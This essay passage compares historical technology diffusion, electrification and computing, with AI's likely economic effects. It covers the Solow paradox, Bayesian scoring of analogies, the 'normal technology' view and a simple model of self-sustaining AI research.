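Economists have already tried to apply a lesson from electrification to a newer technology. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Three years later, Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. The large gains came two decades later, after many manufacturers had replaced buildings and layouts designed around steam. On this argument, the disappointing figures of the 1980s didn't show that computers were useless, and economists could expect productivity to grow faster once businesses had reorganised around them.

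The analogy between computing and factory electrification looked excellent for only a few years. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, then nearly 3 percent a year for roughly the next ten years. Economists credited much of the increase to computers and the industries that made them. Growth then fell back to about 1.5 percent a year in the 15 years after 2005. Factory electrification, by contrast, coincided with faster growth throughout the 1920s, and American productivity kept growing quickly for decades after that, for many reasons besides electricity.

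David did not attach a date or a probability to his expectation, so nobody can give it a Brier score. The analogy alone does not supply a date, because the result depends on which event counts as the start of computing. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, about 37 years before factory productivity began to grow faster. Adding the same delay to the first commercial computers of 1951 gives 1988, adding it to the microprocessor of 1971 gives 2008, and adding it to IBM's personal computer of 1981 gives 2018. Productivity growth accelerated in 1995, near the beginning of that thirty-year span.

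Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much credit the analogy deserves, using invented numbers. Suppose a reader in 1990 thought David's view and a rival view, that computers would never do much for productivity, were equally likely. A clear acceleration within 15 years was 50 percent likely under David's view and 20 percent likely under the rival view. After the 1990s, her confidence in David's view should have risen from 50 to 71 percent. Now suppose she had also concluded from electrification that the gains would last. A slowdown within another decade or so was then only 20 percent likely under this version of David's view, and 60 percent likely under the rival view. After the slowdown, her confidence should have fallen to about 45 percent, slightly below where she started.

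A reader who took only the more modest lesson, that the gains would come late because businesses had to reorganise first, would have kept most of that credit. That lesson is probably the part of judging delays that carries over to AI. A forecaster who knows the history of factory power can ask what has to change before a technology brings gains, and who has a reason to put off changing it. She can't learn from that history how many years the change will take or how long the gains will last. We also remember the dynamo analogy because it seemed to come true in the 1990s, so anyone checking how reliable such analogies are would have to collect the ones that economists have forgotten.

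### Will AI spread as earlier technologies did?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that skill at forecasting electrification or computing would carry over to AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so calling AI normal doesn't imply that it will be unimportant. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is slow even if the methods improve quickly, so they expect the economic effects to take decades. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, developers also have to learn from cautious use in the real world, which they can't hurry much. Driverless cars, for example, worked in demonstrations long before the public could hail one.

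The history of factory power supports this view. Motors were already a practical product in the 1890s, and most of the delay came afterwards. The forecasters in the institute's tournament underestimated benchmark scores, but that isn't evidence against the view, which allows for rapid progress in methods. The view would be in doubt if businesses outside software, across many industries, reorganised around AI in two or three years.

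People who expect a break with the past can answer that AI may remove the causes of the old delays. Electric motors were of limited use in factories designed around drive shafts. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into existing companies, since they already know how to give work to remote employees. It could also help plan any reorganisation still needed. Laws, liability and distrust would remain obstacles, but new companies could grow alongside the old ones, as they did when electric factories were built on new sites.

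Their more important argument concerns research. Dynamos did not invent better dynamos, but AI systems can help to develop better AI systems. Whether this feedback sustains itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips, and that each doubling of all the research done so far makes the systems r doublings more efficient. Since more efficient systems do more research, each doubling of efficiency takes

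2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21 percent less time than the last, and progress speeds up until something else limits it. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35 percent longer, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work. The feedback is real in both cases, but it sustains itself only if r is at least 1.

Partial automation has a much smaller effect. If AI did 80 percent of the research work instantly and people did the other 20 percent at their old speed, research would go five times as fast. A company could therefore report that AI does most of its research work even though no runaway process has begun. Experiments that need scarce chips also limit the speedup, because faster AI systems still have to wait for results.

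Evidence published in 2026 is inconclusive. METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that progress sped up, but AI companies were also spending more on chips and staff, which could explain the speedup. Better evidence would show how much progress in methods sped up with chips and staff held constant, and whether that speedup grew or shrank as the systems got better.

Older technologies offer weak precedents for the feedback. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, machine tools made parts for better machine tools, and engineers have designed chips on computers for decades. None of these by itself produced a lasting acceleration in the whole economy. Supporters of the normal view can take that as a base rate. Their opponents can reply that people did the inventing in every case, and forecasters can't learn from any practice set which side is right about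 that.

### Questions that history can still help with

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, retrodiction could train people to answer most questions about AI's effects. Examples include how many years will pass between a working product and its use in half of hospitals, whether small firms will adopt it before large ones, how far prices will fall, and when any gain will show up in output per hour. For each of these questions, an organiser can find dozens of earlier technologies, including failures.

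If AI research becomes self-sustaining, history remains useful for the period before that happens and for the limits that would still apply afterwards, such as the time it takes to build robots, power stations and chip factories even with excellent plans. A practice set for this scenario should include the fastest expansions on record as well as typical ones. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944. Forecasters could also practise on how quickly research gave diminishing returns in industries that have records of both effort and results, such as chips or crop breeding. They could not practise on an economy in which machines do the research, because there has never been one.

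A forecaster can keep the two parts of the problem separate. Suppose she gives self-sustaining AI research a 30 percent chance. She thinks AI would do half of all office work by 2040 with 70 percent probability if that happens, and with 15 percent probability if AI spreads like earlier technologies. Her overall forecast is

0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 31.5 percent.

Retrodiction bears most directly on the 15 percent. If practice led her to raise it to 25 percent, her overall forecast would rise to 38.5 percent. If she instead raised the chance of the feedback to 60 percent, her forecast would rise to 48 percent, but she couldn't use any score on retrodictions about electric motors to check whether that change was right.
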